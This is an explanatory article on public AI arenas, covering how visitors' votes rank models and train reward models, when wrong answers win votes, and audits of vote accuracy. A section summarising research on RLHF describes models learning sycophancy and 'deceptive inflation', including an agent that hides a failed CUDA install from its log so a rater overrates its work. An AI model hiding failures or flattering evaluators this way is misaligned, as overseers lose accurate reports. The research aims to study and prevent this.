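# Crowd votes on AI answers that the voters cannot check

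## What an arena vote records, and when the voter cannot check the answer

An arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models, compare the answers and vote for the one they prefer. AI developers use the votes to rank and train models. The largest of these sites is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. The votes measure preference, and visitors sometimes prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Researchers have tried to find out how often this happens and what models learn from those votes.

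Surge AI, which supplies human-labelled data to AI developers, published one such vote from its own audit of 500. The visitor voted for an answer that claimed a 9-inch round cake pan is equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, over an answer that correctly explained that the two pans hold different volumes.

A voter could have checked the answer in a few seconds with school geometry. The round pan has a radius of 4.5 inches, so its area is π × 4.5², or about 64 square inches. The rectangular pan covers 9 × 13 = 117 square inches. At the same depth, the round pan holds a little over half as much batter. Even without the formula, a voter could see that the round pan is smaller, because a 9-inch circle fits inside a 9-inch square, and the rectangular pan is that square with four extra inches on one side. A web search would also have worked, since baking sites publish these figures (Sally's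 Baking Addiction's *Cake Pan Sizes & Conversions* gives 63 and 117). Surge AI's explanation, that the winning answer looked more confident, may be right, but a vote does not show the voter's reason.

### One battle, step by step

Arena calls each comparison a battle. The visitor types their own prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes four voting buttons on the site in 2023 and 2024: one for each model, one for a tie, and one, "both are bad", that rejects both answers. The models' names appear only after the vote. Arena's help page *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, gives the same sequence and adds that the site then draws new models for the next prompt.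 According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that visitors cast after learning the names do not count towards the official rankings. These rules keep a model's reputation out of the vote, but they do not help a visitor work out which answer is true.

The site also does not ask voters which answer is true. Arena's *How It Works* tells them to decide which answer "best fits your needs", so someone who votes for a mistaken but useful answer has followed the instructions. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the platform, explains that voters make a simple comparison instead of giving a score because a large crowd of strangers could not be expected to apply one grading rubric consistently.

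What remains afterwards is a thin record. Chen and colleagues worked from a public log of 1,799,991 battles between April 2023 and August 2024. Each row gives the two models, the vote, the time, a scrambled identifier for the voter, the language of the prompt, the lengths of the texts and some labels for the type of prompt, such as code or mathematics. There is no prompt or answer text in it, and no sign of whether the voter ran the code or looked anything up. Arena has also released smaller datasets that include the conversations, and with those a researcher can go back and judge the answers. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), for example, *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026)

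 had an AI model score every answer in its sample for factual accuracy. The same paper points out that voting is voluntary, so the data reflect people who chose to use the site and then chose to vote.

Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 arena votes by January 2024. On 28 January 2026 the company changed its name from LMArena to Arena, saying it had outgrown the "LM" (for language model), and reported more than 5 million monthly users. Five months later its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, reported over 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. Compar:IA, a smaller arena backed by the French government, opened to the public in October 2024. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 French-language votes from it.

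### From votes to a ranking

Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each AI model a single strength score. The gap between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other. On the scale that Arena borrows from chess ratings, the formula is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. Suppose model A wins 60% of its decisive votes against model B (a decisive vote is one for either answer, as opposed to "tie" or "both are bad"). The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The base-10 logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.176, and 400 times that is about 70, so A leads B by about 70 points. If B also wins 60% of its votes against a third model, C, then A should lead C by about 140 points and beat it about 69% of the time, even if A and C have never met.

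Arena fits the scores of hundreds of models together, choosing the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. It adopted this method in December 2023 in place of the Elo system from chess, which gives recent games more weight. That weighting suits a chess player who improves, but most AI models do not change after release. A tie counted as half a win and half a loss.

The formula does not include whether an answer is correct. Suppose two models split 100 decisive votes evenly, and then ten voters switch to model A because a wrong answer from A fooled them. The count becomes 60 to 40, and A gains the same 70-point lead it would have earned by giving better answers. Arena does offer corrections, such as style control, which estimates the scores with length and formatting held equal.

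### From votes to training data

Each decisive vote is also a preference label, a record that a person preferred one answer to another. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score that predicts how well people will like it. Training adjusts the scores until the answers people preferred tend to score higher. Arena has built a reward model from millions of its own votes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Human raters can also supply the scores directly. If voters miss an error in the answer they prefer, the label still counts in that answer's favor.

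Arena votes have been used to train reward models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, lists part of a public set of 140,000 Arena votes among the data for its reward model, along with another preference dataset and synthetic safety examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same mixture for RLHF. Arena also shares some of its visitors' feedback with model developers.

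### Three ways for a wrong answer to win

A vote for a wrong answer looks the same whether the voter could not check the answer, could have checked it but did not, or saw the error and liked the answer better anyway.

Chen and colleagues offer a simple model of how a voter reaches a verdict. The voter perceives each answer as having some quality, q_A or q_B, and has a threshold r for what is acceptable. If both qualities fall below r, the voter presses "both are bad". Otherwise the answer with the higher perceived quality wins. Perceived quality depends partly on how closely the voter looks, so an error lowers it only if the voter notices, and even then perhaps not by enough to make the answer lose.

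Voters often cannot check an answer, because people ask questions when they do not know the answer. One of Arena's own examples of a checkable claim is about which statement can disable a function in Verilog, a language for designing hardware, and few people could judge that on sight. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 conversations that found 12 responses with factual claims, 9 of them with at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number slightly off or an invented book title under a real author's name. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. But one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until they caught it making something up. The sample is tiny, but the expert's case illustrates that whether someone can check an answer depends on the person as well as the question.

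The cake-pan vote looks more like a failure to check, although the voter may have found the geometry hard. Surge AI asserts that Arena's visitors skim for two seconds and click, but gives no timings. Goedecke, a software engineer, suggests why people might not bother to check. Someone debugging real code soon discovers that an answer does not work, while someone who asks a question just to compare two models may never find out. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it seems plausible. If it is right, arena voters are easier to fool than the same people at work.

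Other voters do know about the error. In *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, Arena compares two hypothetical answers, one very helpful but only 90% true and the other entirely true but containing very little. Arena thinks people would choose the sparse answer only when the stakes are extremely high. That is a guess about its visitors, and their choice surely depends on which 10% is false, since a baker might forgive a wrong date in the history of sponge cake but not a wrong pan size.

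A fact-checking tool could help a voter who lacks the knowledge to check an answer, and a reason to care could help a voter who has that knowledge but does not use it. Neither would change the vote of someone who has already weighed an answer's error and accepted it.

### What a check costs

A single fact is often easy to check, as with the cake pans, but a whole answer takes more work. When Arena began fact-checking a sample of its battles in 2026, it found at least one claim that could be verified on the web in 76% of text battles, with an average of five claims per answer. A conscientious voter would therefore need around ten searches to check both answers before voting. About 87% of the claims were true, so roughly seven searches in eight would turn up nothing wrong. Arena calls manual fact-checking "slow and labor-intensive" and accepts that votes may not always reflect factuality. Searches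 can also mislead voters, as the fact-check of 50 conversations found false statistics that even reputable reference works repeat.

To check a program, the voter has to run it. This may take a minute for a short script and much longer if the code needs particular libraries, data or a larger project around it. One successful run is also weak evidence that the code is correct. A function meant to find the largest number in a list by starting from zero and keeping anything bigger will work on every list that contains a positive number, but return zero for a list of negative ones. The voter will find the bug only if they think to try such a list. Coding accounted for 280,000 of 1.5 million votes, or 19%, according to a presentation by Chiang and colleagues.

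Proofs are usually even harder to check, because the reader can't run them and has to follow each step. One bad step can invalidate the whole proof. A well-known false proof that 1 equals 2 uses ordinary algebra except for one line that divides by zero. A reader who knows the trick spots it at once, but in a long proof the error may be a false claim that sounds standard, and finding it can take nearly as much expertise as writing the proof. Some mathematical answers are easier to check. A voter who has two proposed solutions to an equation can substitute each one and see which works, without knowing how to solve the equation.

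### Counting the wrong answers that win

The most direct measure of the problem is the wrong-answer win rate, which is the share of decisive votes that go to the incorrect answer when exactly one answer in the pair is correct. The rate would be 0% if voters always chose the correct answer and about 50% if they chose at random. A rate above 50% would mean that something about the wrong answers attracted votes.

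Published figures often use other denominators, and the choice makes a large difference. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 votes on factual questions, both answers are right in 500, both are wrong in 200, and exactly one is right in 300. Of those 300 votes, 180 go to the right answer, 60 to the wrong one, and 60 to "tie" or "both are bad". Where both answers are wrong, 150 of the 200 votes choose one answer over the other.

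| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-answer win rate | 60 of 240 decisive votes | 25% |
| Share of all pairs with one correct answer | 60 of 300 | 20% |
| Share of all votes in which a wrong answer beat a right one | 60 of 1,000 | 6% |
| Share of all wrong answers shown that won | 210 of 700 | 30% |

The last row is the easiest to misread because it includes 150 wins in battles where both answers were wrong.

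The share of votes that pick a winner can also change over time. Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" made up 17.1% of votes on average across pairs of models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, replacing decisive votes. A rate calculated from all votes could therefore fall between two years even if voters had become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

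A low wrong-answer win rate does not prove that voters spotted the errors, because they may have preferred the correct answer for its clarity. To learn whether they noticed the errors, a researcher has to ask them to judge the answers as right or wrong. This gives the error detection rate, which is the share of wrong answers that a judge recognises as wrong.

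## What theory predicts when voters cannot see errors

A voter who recognises an error will usually vote against the answer that contains it. How often wrong answers win therefore depends on how many errors voters notice and on how they choose when they notice none. A small model separates these two influences and shows the conditions under which wrong answers win most of the votes.

### One right answer and one wrong answer

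Take a battle in which exactly one answer is correct and the visitor votes for one of the two. With probability d, the visitor notices the error. The wrong answer then still wins with a small probability e, because some people knowingly prefer a helpful answer with a flaw in it. With probability 1 − d, the visitor notices nothing and chooses by style, which here means everything about an answer except its correctness. In that case the wrong answer wins with probability q. Altogether:

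$$P(\text{wrong wins}) = d \cdot e + (1-d) \cdot q$$

Suppose voters notice 40% of errors (d = 0.4), vote for the wrong answer anyway in 5% of those cases (e = 0.05), and pick the wrong answer 60% of the time when they miss the error (q = 0.6). In 1,000 such battles, they notice the error 400 times, and the wrong answer wins 20 of those. It also wins 360 of the remaining 600, for a total of 380, or 38%. If q rises to 0.8, the wrong answer wins 480 of the 600 and 500 in all, so the votes are no better than coin tosses even though voters catch just as many errors.

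Setting the formula above one half and rearranging gives the condition for wrong answers to win most votes (when q is above one half):

$$d < \frac{q - \tfrac{1}{2}}{q - e}$$

| q (wrong answer's chance when nobody notices) | Wrong answers win most votes if voters notice fewer than |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | never |
| 0.6 | 18% of errors |
| 0.7 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 47% |
| 1.0 | 53% |

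The table assumes e = 0.05. Careless voters cannot give wrong answers a majority unless style also favors those answers. Even if style always favored the wrong answer, the right answer would stay slightly ahead if voters noticed 53% of errors.

The model leaves out false alarms. It counts a voter who wrongly faults the correct answer as someone who noticed nothing, and such votes raise q. It also treats every prompt alike, which matters more. Suppose that 80% of voters notice the error on half of all prompts, and nobody does on the other half. The average d is still 0.4, and with q = 0.6 wrong answers still win 38% of votes overall, but they win 16% on the easy prompts and 60% on the hard ones.

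### Why more votes do not cure this

The usual argument for trusting a crowd comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it in modern form. A group chooses between a right and a wrong option by majority vote. If the voters judge independently, and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then a larger (odd-numbered) group is more likely to be right, and that likelihood approaches certainty as the group grows.

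With p below one half, the same mathematics runs the other way. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the speed. For an odd number n of voters, the majority is right with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$$

if p is above one half, and at most

$$e^{-2n(1/2-p)^2}$$

if p is below it (here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718). In the example with a 38% wrong-answer win rate, each voter is right with probability 0.62. Three such voters reach the right verdict 68% of the time, and 101 of them more than 99% of the time. On the hard prompts, where p is 0.4, three voters are right 35% of the time and 101 voters only about 2%.

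A crowd can therefore do worse than one person. In the mixed example, a single voter picks the right answer 62% of the time. A huge crowd nearly always picks the right answer on the easy half of the prompts and almost never on the hard half, so it is right only about 50% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry explains that voters who look at the same misleading evidence tend to make the same mistake, so their errors do not cancel. Secret voting does not help, because the voters still share the evidence. In an arena, the shared evidence would be the confident tone of the answer.

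In an arena, only the visitor who wrote the prompt votes on the answers, so each question has one voter rather than a jury. The arena pools these votes by model across different prompts. Whether the voters' errors average out depends on the kind of error.

Suppose a polished model and a plain one meet in battles where exactly one of them is right, and the plain model is right in 55% of these battles. If everyone voted for the correct answer, the plain model would lead by about 35 points on Arena's scale. If voters instead notice only 40% of errors, with e = 0.05 as before, and choose at random when they notice nothing, the plain model wins 51.8% of votes and leads by about 13 points. The random choices shrink its lead, but with enough votes the ranking will still show it ahead.

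A consistent preference for polish can rank the less accurate model first. Suppose that voters who notice no errors choose the polished model 60% of the time, whichever answer is right. It then wins 74% of the battles in which it is correct and 38% of those in which it is wrong. Overall it takes 54.2% of the votes and leads by about 29 points, despite being right less often. The standard error on that share is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 votes and 0.16 with 100,000, so more votes only make the wrong order look more certain. The plain model would regain the lead only if voters noticed about 69% of errors. Style control could remove some of the bias, to the extent that voters' preference depends on features it measures, such as length.

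In this example, wrong answers win only 33% of the votes, so even a win rate well below one half does not guarantee that the better model ranks higher. The ranking depends on whether voters' mistakes favor some models over others.

The same distinction carries over to training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study models that agree with a user's mistaken belief, but their main theorem covers any trait of an answer. They assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, so that sampling noise plays no part. Under RLHF, the probability of each answer y to a prompt x then changes according to

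$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where r is the reward model's score and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. They prove that a trait becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with the exponential term.

Suppose a language model answers one kind of question wrongly 20% of the time, and its wrong answers win 60% of votes against its right ones. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to those votes scores the wrong answers higher by ln(60/40), about 0.41. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by 1.5, which raises the share of wrong answers from 20% to 27%. With β = 5, the share rises to 65%. If wrong answers win only 38% of votes, training with β = 1 cuts their share to 13%. The threshold for training is therefore also one half, and because a reward model takes the prompt as input,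 the threshold can apply separately to each kind of question. Training on votes from the mixed example could make a model more accurate on the easy prompts and less accurate on the hard ones.

Shapira and his co-authors also conjecture that the bias towards agreement is worse when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. Someone who asks a question based on a false premise is likely to find an answer that shares the premise more convincing than a stranger would. If they are right, arenas are especially prone to this bias, because the visitor always both writes the prompt and judges the answers.

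### Raters who see only part of what happened

In the vote model, some answers happen to have more style than others. But a system rewarded for human approval also has an incentive to influence what people notice. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze what happens when human raters see only part of what an AI system did.

In this setting, an AI agent carries out a task over several steps, and the sequence of events has a true value to the human. The human sees only part of what happened, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what probably happened. When comparing two logs, the human tends to prefer the one whose events, given that belief, have the higher expected value. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the human had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore favors the behavior that looks best to the human, which may differ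 from the behavior that is best.

Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both relative to the truly optimal behavior. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent makes the human overestimate its work by more, on average, and so looks better. In *overjustification*, the agent makes the human underestimate its work by less but delivers less true value, because it spends effort on justifying its work. The main theorem assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation. Under that assumption, if RLHF selects a behavior that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal behavior does not look optimal to the human, the selected behavior must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

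In their example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its graphics chips. The human gains 1 point from the drivers and another 10 if CUDA works, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. The agent can also run the installation with a command that suppresses error messages. If it hides a failure this way, the human loses one more point, and the log shows only the drivers, just as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA. Suppose a human who sees this log thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely.

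| What happened after the drivers were in place | True value | Value as it looks from the log |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs successfully | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stops without trying | 1 | −2 |

The −2 is the average of 1 and −5. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, honest logging has an expected value of 3.5, and the human also estimates it at 3.5. Hiding errors is worth only 3, but the human estimates it at 4.5, so RLHF selects it, which is an example of deceptive inflation. A more suspicious human would be harder to fool, but hiding still looks better unless the human, on seeing a log that doesn't mention CUDA, puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

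Strong suspicion can cause the other failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and the human is 90% sure that a silent log conceals an error. The agent's best choice is to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but this human would value it at −4.4. Trying the CUDA installation with full logging has an expected value of −2.5, and the human values it correctly, so RLHF selects the attempt. The agent loses 3.5 points of expected value so that the human can see the outcome. In another of the paper's examples, an agent prints a long log that the user does not want, because the log proves that the installation worked. A chatbot that pads a short correct answer with unwanted working would be doing something similar.

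One remedy is to model what the human believes and correct for it. Lang and colleagues prove that this works in some cases and cannot work in others. Choices between logs reveal only the average value of the events that the human thinks could lie behind each log. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how much the human values each case separately. A learner could assign a high value to suppressing errors and still fit every choice. In the example with the long log, the choices do determine the human's values. Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF picked a suboptimal action every time. It led to the best action in three, and they attribute one of those to luck.

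The theory assumes that people calculate expected values over everything that might have happened, which nobody does. The paper calls this assumption optimistic and predicts that problems in practice will be at least as bad as the theory predicts. That seems plausible, but the examples are deliberately tiny. They establish that an incentive exists but don't measure its strength in a commercial chatbot.

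Unlike someone reading a log, an arena voter can see the whole answer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the theory to this case. Their example is an attempted proof that the evaluator can read in full but isn't competent to check. They describe an evaluator's judgment as a sum over features, each weighted by how much the evaluator likes it and how strongly the evaluator believes it is present. A vote for a false proof may then come from someone who values correctness highly and mistakenly believes the proof is correct. If a developer knew about that belief, the vote would count as evidence that people want correct proofs. Otherwise, the vote rewards the false proof. *RLHS* (2025) argues more broadly that RLHF goes wrong wherever people are very uncertain about what happened or what will follow.

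### When style is a sensible guide

Style may be a reasonable guide for voters who cannot check an answer. The values of q above, 0.6 and 0.8, assume that style misleads. If confidence or thoroughness usually goes with being right, q falls below one half and style helps.

Psychologists call one version of this the confidence heuristic. People generally sound more certain when they know more, so a listener who knows little does well to defer to a confident speaker. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested this with pairs of students who talked to each other before each picked a suspect from nine photographs. They could choose differently, but the payments rewarded agreement. One student had a good composite picture of the suspect and the other a poor one, and neither could see the other's. In a pilot study without discussion, people with good composites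 chose the right face 73% of the time, and were 71% confident on average when they did. People with poor composites chose it 7% of the time, and were only 38% confident on average in their wrong choices. In the main experiments, the better-informed partner tended to be both more confident and more persuasive, so pairs made better decisions by following confidence.

The same reasoning could apply to AI answers. Suppose a model sounds confident in 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. A voter who picks the more confident answer, and tosses a coin when both sound alike, will be right 70% of the time without checking anything, so q = 0.3. With d = 0.4 and e = 0.05, wrong answers win 20% of votes, compared with 32% if the voter ignored confidence and just tossed a coin (q = 0.5).

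This rule works only as long as confidence depends on knowledge, and that link weakens once developers train models to sound confident. Suppose a model sounds confident in 98% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. When the same voter cannot spot the error, the rule picks the right answer only 54% of the time. Wrong answers then win about 30% of votes instead of 20%. The voter cannot tell from a single battle that the rule has stopped working.

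Training every model equally hard to sound confident would push q towards one half but not past it. For q to rise above one half, wrong answers must be more polished than right ones on average. This could happen if developers train some weaker models harder for style. Frankel and Kartik (2019) show in *Muddled Information* that when people can inflate a signal by spending effort or money, increasing the rewards for a strong signal makes it reveal more about who is good at inflating it and less about underlying quality. In an arena, polish would then reveal which developers had trained for it. The questions themselves could also make wrong answers more polished. If the correct answer to a hard question is that the evidence is mixed, an accurate model has to hedge, while a mistaken one can sound certain.

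Pulford and colleagues limit the heuristic to people with common interests. A customer, for example, has good reason to doubt a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last five more years. A model developer shares only some of the voters' interests. It wants its models to be right, since people stop using software that fails them, but a vote for a wrong answer helps its ranking as much as a vote for a right one.

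Feedback usually discourages people from claiming more confidence than they should. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 184 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser. When participants learned the true weight after each of the first five guesses, they gave low credibility ratings to advisers who had been confident and wrong. In a second study, participants either got no feedback or had to pay for it, and confident advisers swayed them whether or not the advice was accurate. Participants were also less interested in paying to see an adviser's track record when the adviser sounded sure.

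The second study is closer to an arena, which never tells the visitor which answer was right. The study also suggests that d and q are not independent. A confident tone may make a wrong answer more attractive and also discourage the voter from checking it. If the tone raises q from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers d from 0.4 to 0.3, the wrong-answer win rate rises from 38% to just over 50%.

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term *credence good* for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, such as a car repair that may have been unnecessary. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast this with search goods like clothes, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and experience goods like wine, which a buyer can judge after trying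 them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, write that customers of mechanics and doctors worry about paying for work that nobody did and receiving treatment they did not need. These problems resemble deceptive inflation and overjustification.

By this classification, a program is an experience good, because its user finds out whether it works by running it. A subtle historical claim is closer to a credence good. But an arena collects votes before most people would have used the answer, so an untested program is as hard to judge as the historical claim. Reputation, which disciplines wine sellers, does not help much either, because the models are anonymous and a visitor cannot discount the confidence of one that has been wrong before.

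### What d, e and q would have to be

The theory does not give values for d, e and q, and vote counts alone are not enough to estimate them separately. With e = 0.05, a wrong-answer win rate of 38% fits voters who notice 40% of errors and otherwise lean towards the wrong answer (q = 0.6). It fits equally well if voters notice no errors but style usually leads them to the right answer (q = 0.38), or if they notice 60% of errors and nearly always choose the wrong answer when they miss one (q = 0.875). Removing the influence of style would lower the wrong-answer win rate in the last case but raise it in the second.

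Several experiments have measured how often people detect errors, which gives a natural estimate of d. But people asked to look for errors probably look harder than arena visitors do, so these rates may overstate d. Measuring e means finding people who recognised an error and recording how they voted. Measuring q requires votes from people who missed the error. Those votes need to be on answers from current models, because a value measured before developers trained for style may no longer hold.

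## Audits that checked real arena votes against the facts

To find out how often voters go wrong, auditors can take real visitors' votes, judge the same answers more carefully and count the disagreements. The founders of Chatbot Arena did this in 2024, the team behind an arena for scientific questions did it in 2025, and Surge AI has published a similar count. In July 2026 Arena announced that it had fact-checked about 170,000 of its battles using AI agents. All of these auditors had a stake in the result. Three run the arena they checked, and Surge AI sells human judgments that compete with an arena's free ones.

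### Graduate students judge 160 battles again

Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, and either Meta's Llama 2 13B or OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts were Berkeley graduate students, who judged the answers blind. They had instructions to fact-check the answers carefully using tools such as a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

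| | Against Llama 2 13B | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters agreed with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters agreed with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The experts agreed with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate among voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate with each expert | 89.4%, 86.9% | 82.5%, 89.4% |

The experts disagreed with each other mostly on prompts that had no single right answer. Chiang and colleagues report that voters agreed with the experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than the experts agreed among themselves. They attribute most of this gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, but they give no count of those errors.

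The shortfall averages 14.5 points in the battles against Llama but only about one point in those against GPT-3.5, where the voters agreed with expert 2 more often than expert 1 did. Because the sample is small, each percentage has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points, so the difference between the two sets may be partly luck.

The win rates show more clearly how the mistakes affected the ranking. On Arena's scale, GPT-4 Turbo led Llama by about 250 points in the votes and about 350 in the experts' verdicts. For GPT-3.5, the leads were about 200 and 315. Voters ranked the models in the same order as the experts but understated the stronger model's lead, as random mistakes would. However, these matches were lopsided. A small bias towards one model cannot reverse a lead of 300 points, so the audit could not show whether such a bias would reverse a lead of 20.

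### The same test in two other arenas

Two later arenas repeated the design, and the comparison helps to separate missed facts from other reasons for disagreement.

*BigCodeArena* (2025) describes a programming arena that runs the code models write. Two programmers, each with more than five years of experience, rejudged 470 of its sessions. They ran every program, tried out the results and had up to ten minutes per comparison. They agreed with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time, so the voters did as well as a second expert. Many of the disagreements were over pairs of programs that both worked but handled input or error messages differently.

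*Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025) covers BioMotion Arena, where models animate a handful of dots to look like a walking person, and visitors vote for the better animation. Judging the animations takes no specialist knowledge. On 150 battles, voters agreed with two experts between 84.3% and 88.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other about 95% of the time.

A simple calculation puts all three on one scale. Suppose each battle has one answer that an ideal judge would choose. Experts depart from that choice with probability x and voters with probability v, independently of each other. Then:

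$$\text{expert–expert agreement} = (1-x)^2 + x^2$$

$$\text{voter–expert agreement} = (1-x)(1-v) + xv$$

The first equation gives x, and the second then gives v.

| Arena | Voter–expert agreement | Expert–expert agreement | x (experts) | v (voters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 76.9% | 84.6% | 8% | 18% |
| BigCodeArena | 83.2% | 83.2% | 9% | 9% |
| BioMotion Arena | 86.5% | 95.6% | 2% | 12% |

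(The agreement figures are averages, except that 86.5% is the middle of the published range.)

So roughly one vote in eight differed from the ideal choice even when voters only had to watch dots walk, presumably because of haste, unusual taste and misclicks. Some of the 18% in Chatbot Arena probably has the same causes and would remain even if every voter knew all the facts. Subtracting 12 from 18 would not give the rate of factual error, though, because the arenas attracted different people and compared different models.

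The BigCodeArena result suggests that people judge well when they can see whether an answer works. But if experts and voters both overrate polished answers, they make the same mistakes, and the calculation underestimates v.

### Twelve wrong votes out of 133

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena of the same name for questions about the scientific literature. The site retrieves passages from research papers, gives them to two models and asks a visitor to compare the resulting answers, which cite those papers. It also removes bold text and other formatting, so voters see less surface polish than on a general arena.

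Three of the authors each reviewed 50 votes from a random sample of 150 public votes. In 17 cases the reviewer did not know the subject well enough to judge. Of the other 133 votes, they considered 98 (74%) clearly reasonable, 23 (17%) debatable but acceptable, and 12 (9%) wrong.

A reviewer marked a vote "wrong" if they guessed that most reviewers would probably disagree with it, and only one reviewer checked each vote. A vote could therefore be marked wrong because the winning answer rambled, and a vote for a false claim could pass as reasonable if the reviewer missed the error too. The reviewers were also assessing their own platform, so they had an interest in finding few wrong votes.

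With a sample of 133, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 15%. The 17 votes that reviewers left out add uncertainty, because factual errors are hardest to see in unfamiliar subjects. If all 17 were wrong, the rate would be 29 in 150, or 19%.

Another check on SciArena used votes from 102 trained researchers with peer-reviewed publications, who tested the site before the public did. A second expert from the same field judged 400 of their comparisons and agreed with the original voter 82% of the time. When the original voters judged their own comparisons again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time. Voters' own inconsistency therefore explains only part of the disagreement between experts.

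Wrong votes that make up only 9% of the total could still distort a ranking if most of them favored the same few models. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that poor-quality votes can corrupt an arena's rankings when they make up only 10% of the total. They studied apathetic visitors and people trying to promote a particular model, rather than conscientious scientists who miss an error.

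### Surge AI's 52%

Surge AI analyzed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. This is by far the worst result of any audit, and the hardest to interpret. The company has not explained how it chose the votes, who judged them, what instructions the judges had or whether they knew how the visitor had voted. It heads the finding "52% Wrong", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

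The meaning of the 52% disagreement rate depends on how many verdicts were possible. If the judges had to pick one of the two answers, tossing a coin would produce 50% disagreement, so the voters would have done no better than chance. If the judges could also choose "tie" or "both are bad", chance disagreement would be much higher. Suppose voters and judges each pick either answer 35% of the time and use the other two buttons 15% of the time each. Random choices in those proportions would disagree 71% of the time, so a rate of 52% would mean that the voters did better than chance.

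People can also disagree about two correct answers simply because their preferences differ. Arena asks voters which answer suits their needs, and a professional judge may want something else, such as a shorter answer or a different tone. The Berkeley students, who were told to look for errors, disagreed with voters on between 17% and 27% of battles. Surge AI's figure is two or three times as high, but a stricter standard or an unusual sample could explain that as easily as careless voters could.

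The company gives two examples in which the winning answer was plainly false. One is the cake pans. In the other, voters preferred an answer that said Dorothy speaks one of her lines in *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, but she says it when she arrives in Oz. These examples show that false answers sometimes beat true ones. But the company picked them as emblematic, so they don't show how many of its 260 or so disagreements were about facts.

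Surge AI also has a commercial reason to think poorly of unpaid voters. In *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, a discussion that jumploops opened on Hacker News, a commenter pointed out that the company essentially sells expert advice. Another disputed Surge AI's description of visitors who skim for two seconds, and said they personally asked only about niche subjects they knew well enough to spot mistakes in. Someone else replied that this was hardly typical.

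*RSI Arena* (2026) provides a little data on voters' attention in a different arena, from four days of voting at an AI conference and online. The organizers slipped in battles where one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of 102 of these checks. The organizers also discarded 394 of 1,685 ordinary votes, or 23%, when they removed noisy votes and their own. The check results count against the idea that voters barely look at the answers, but conference visitors are probably more attentive than the general public, and an off-topic answer is much easier to notice than a wrong date.

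### How Arena labels a battle

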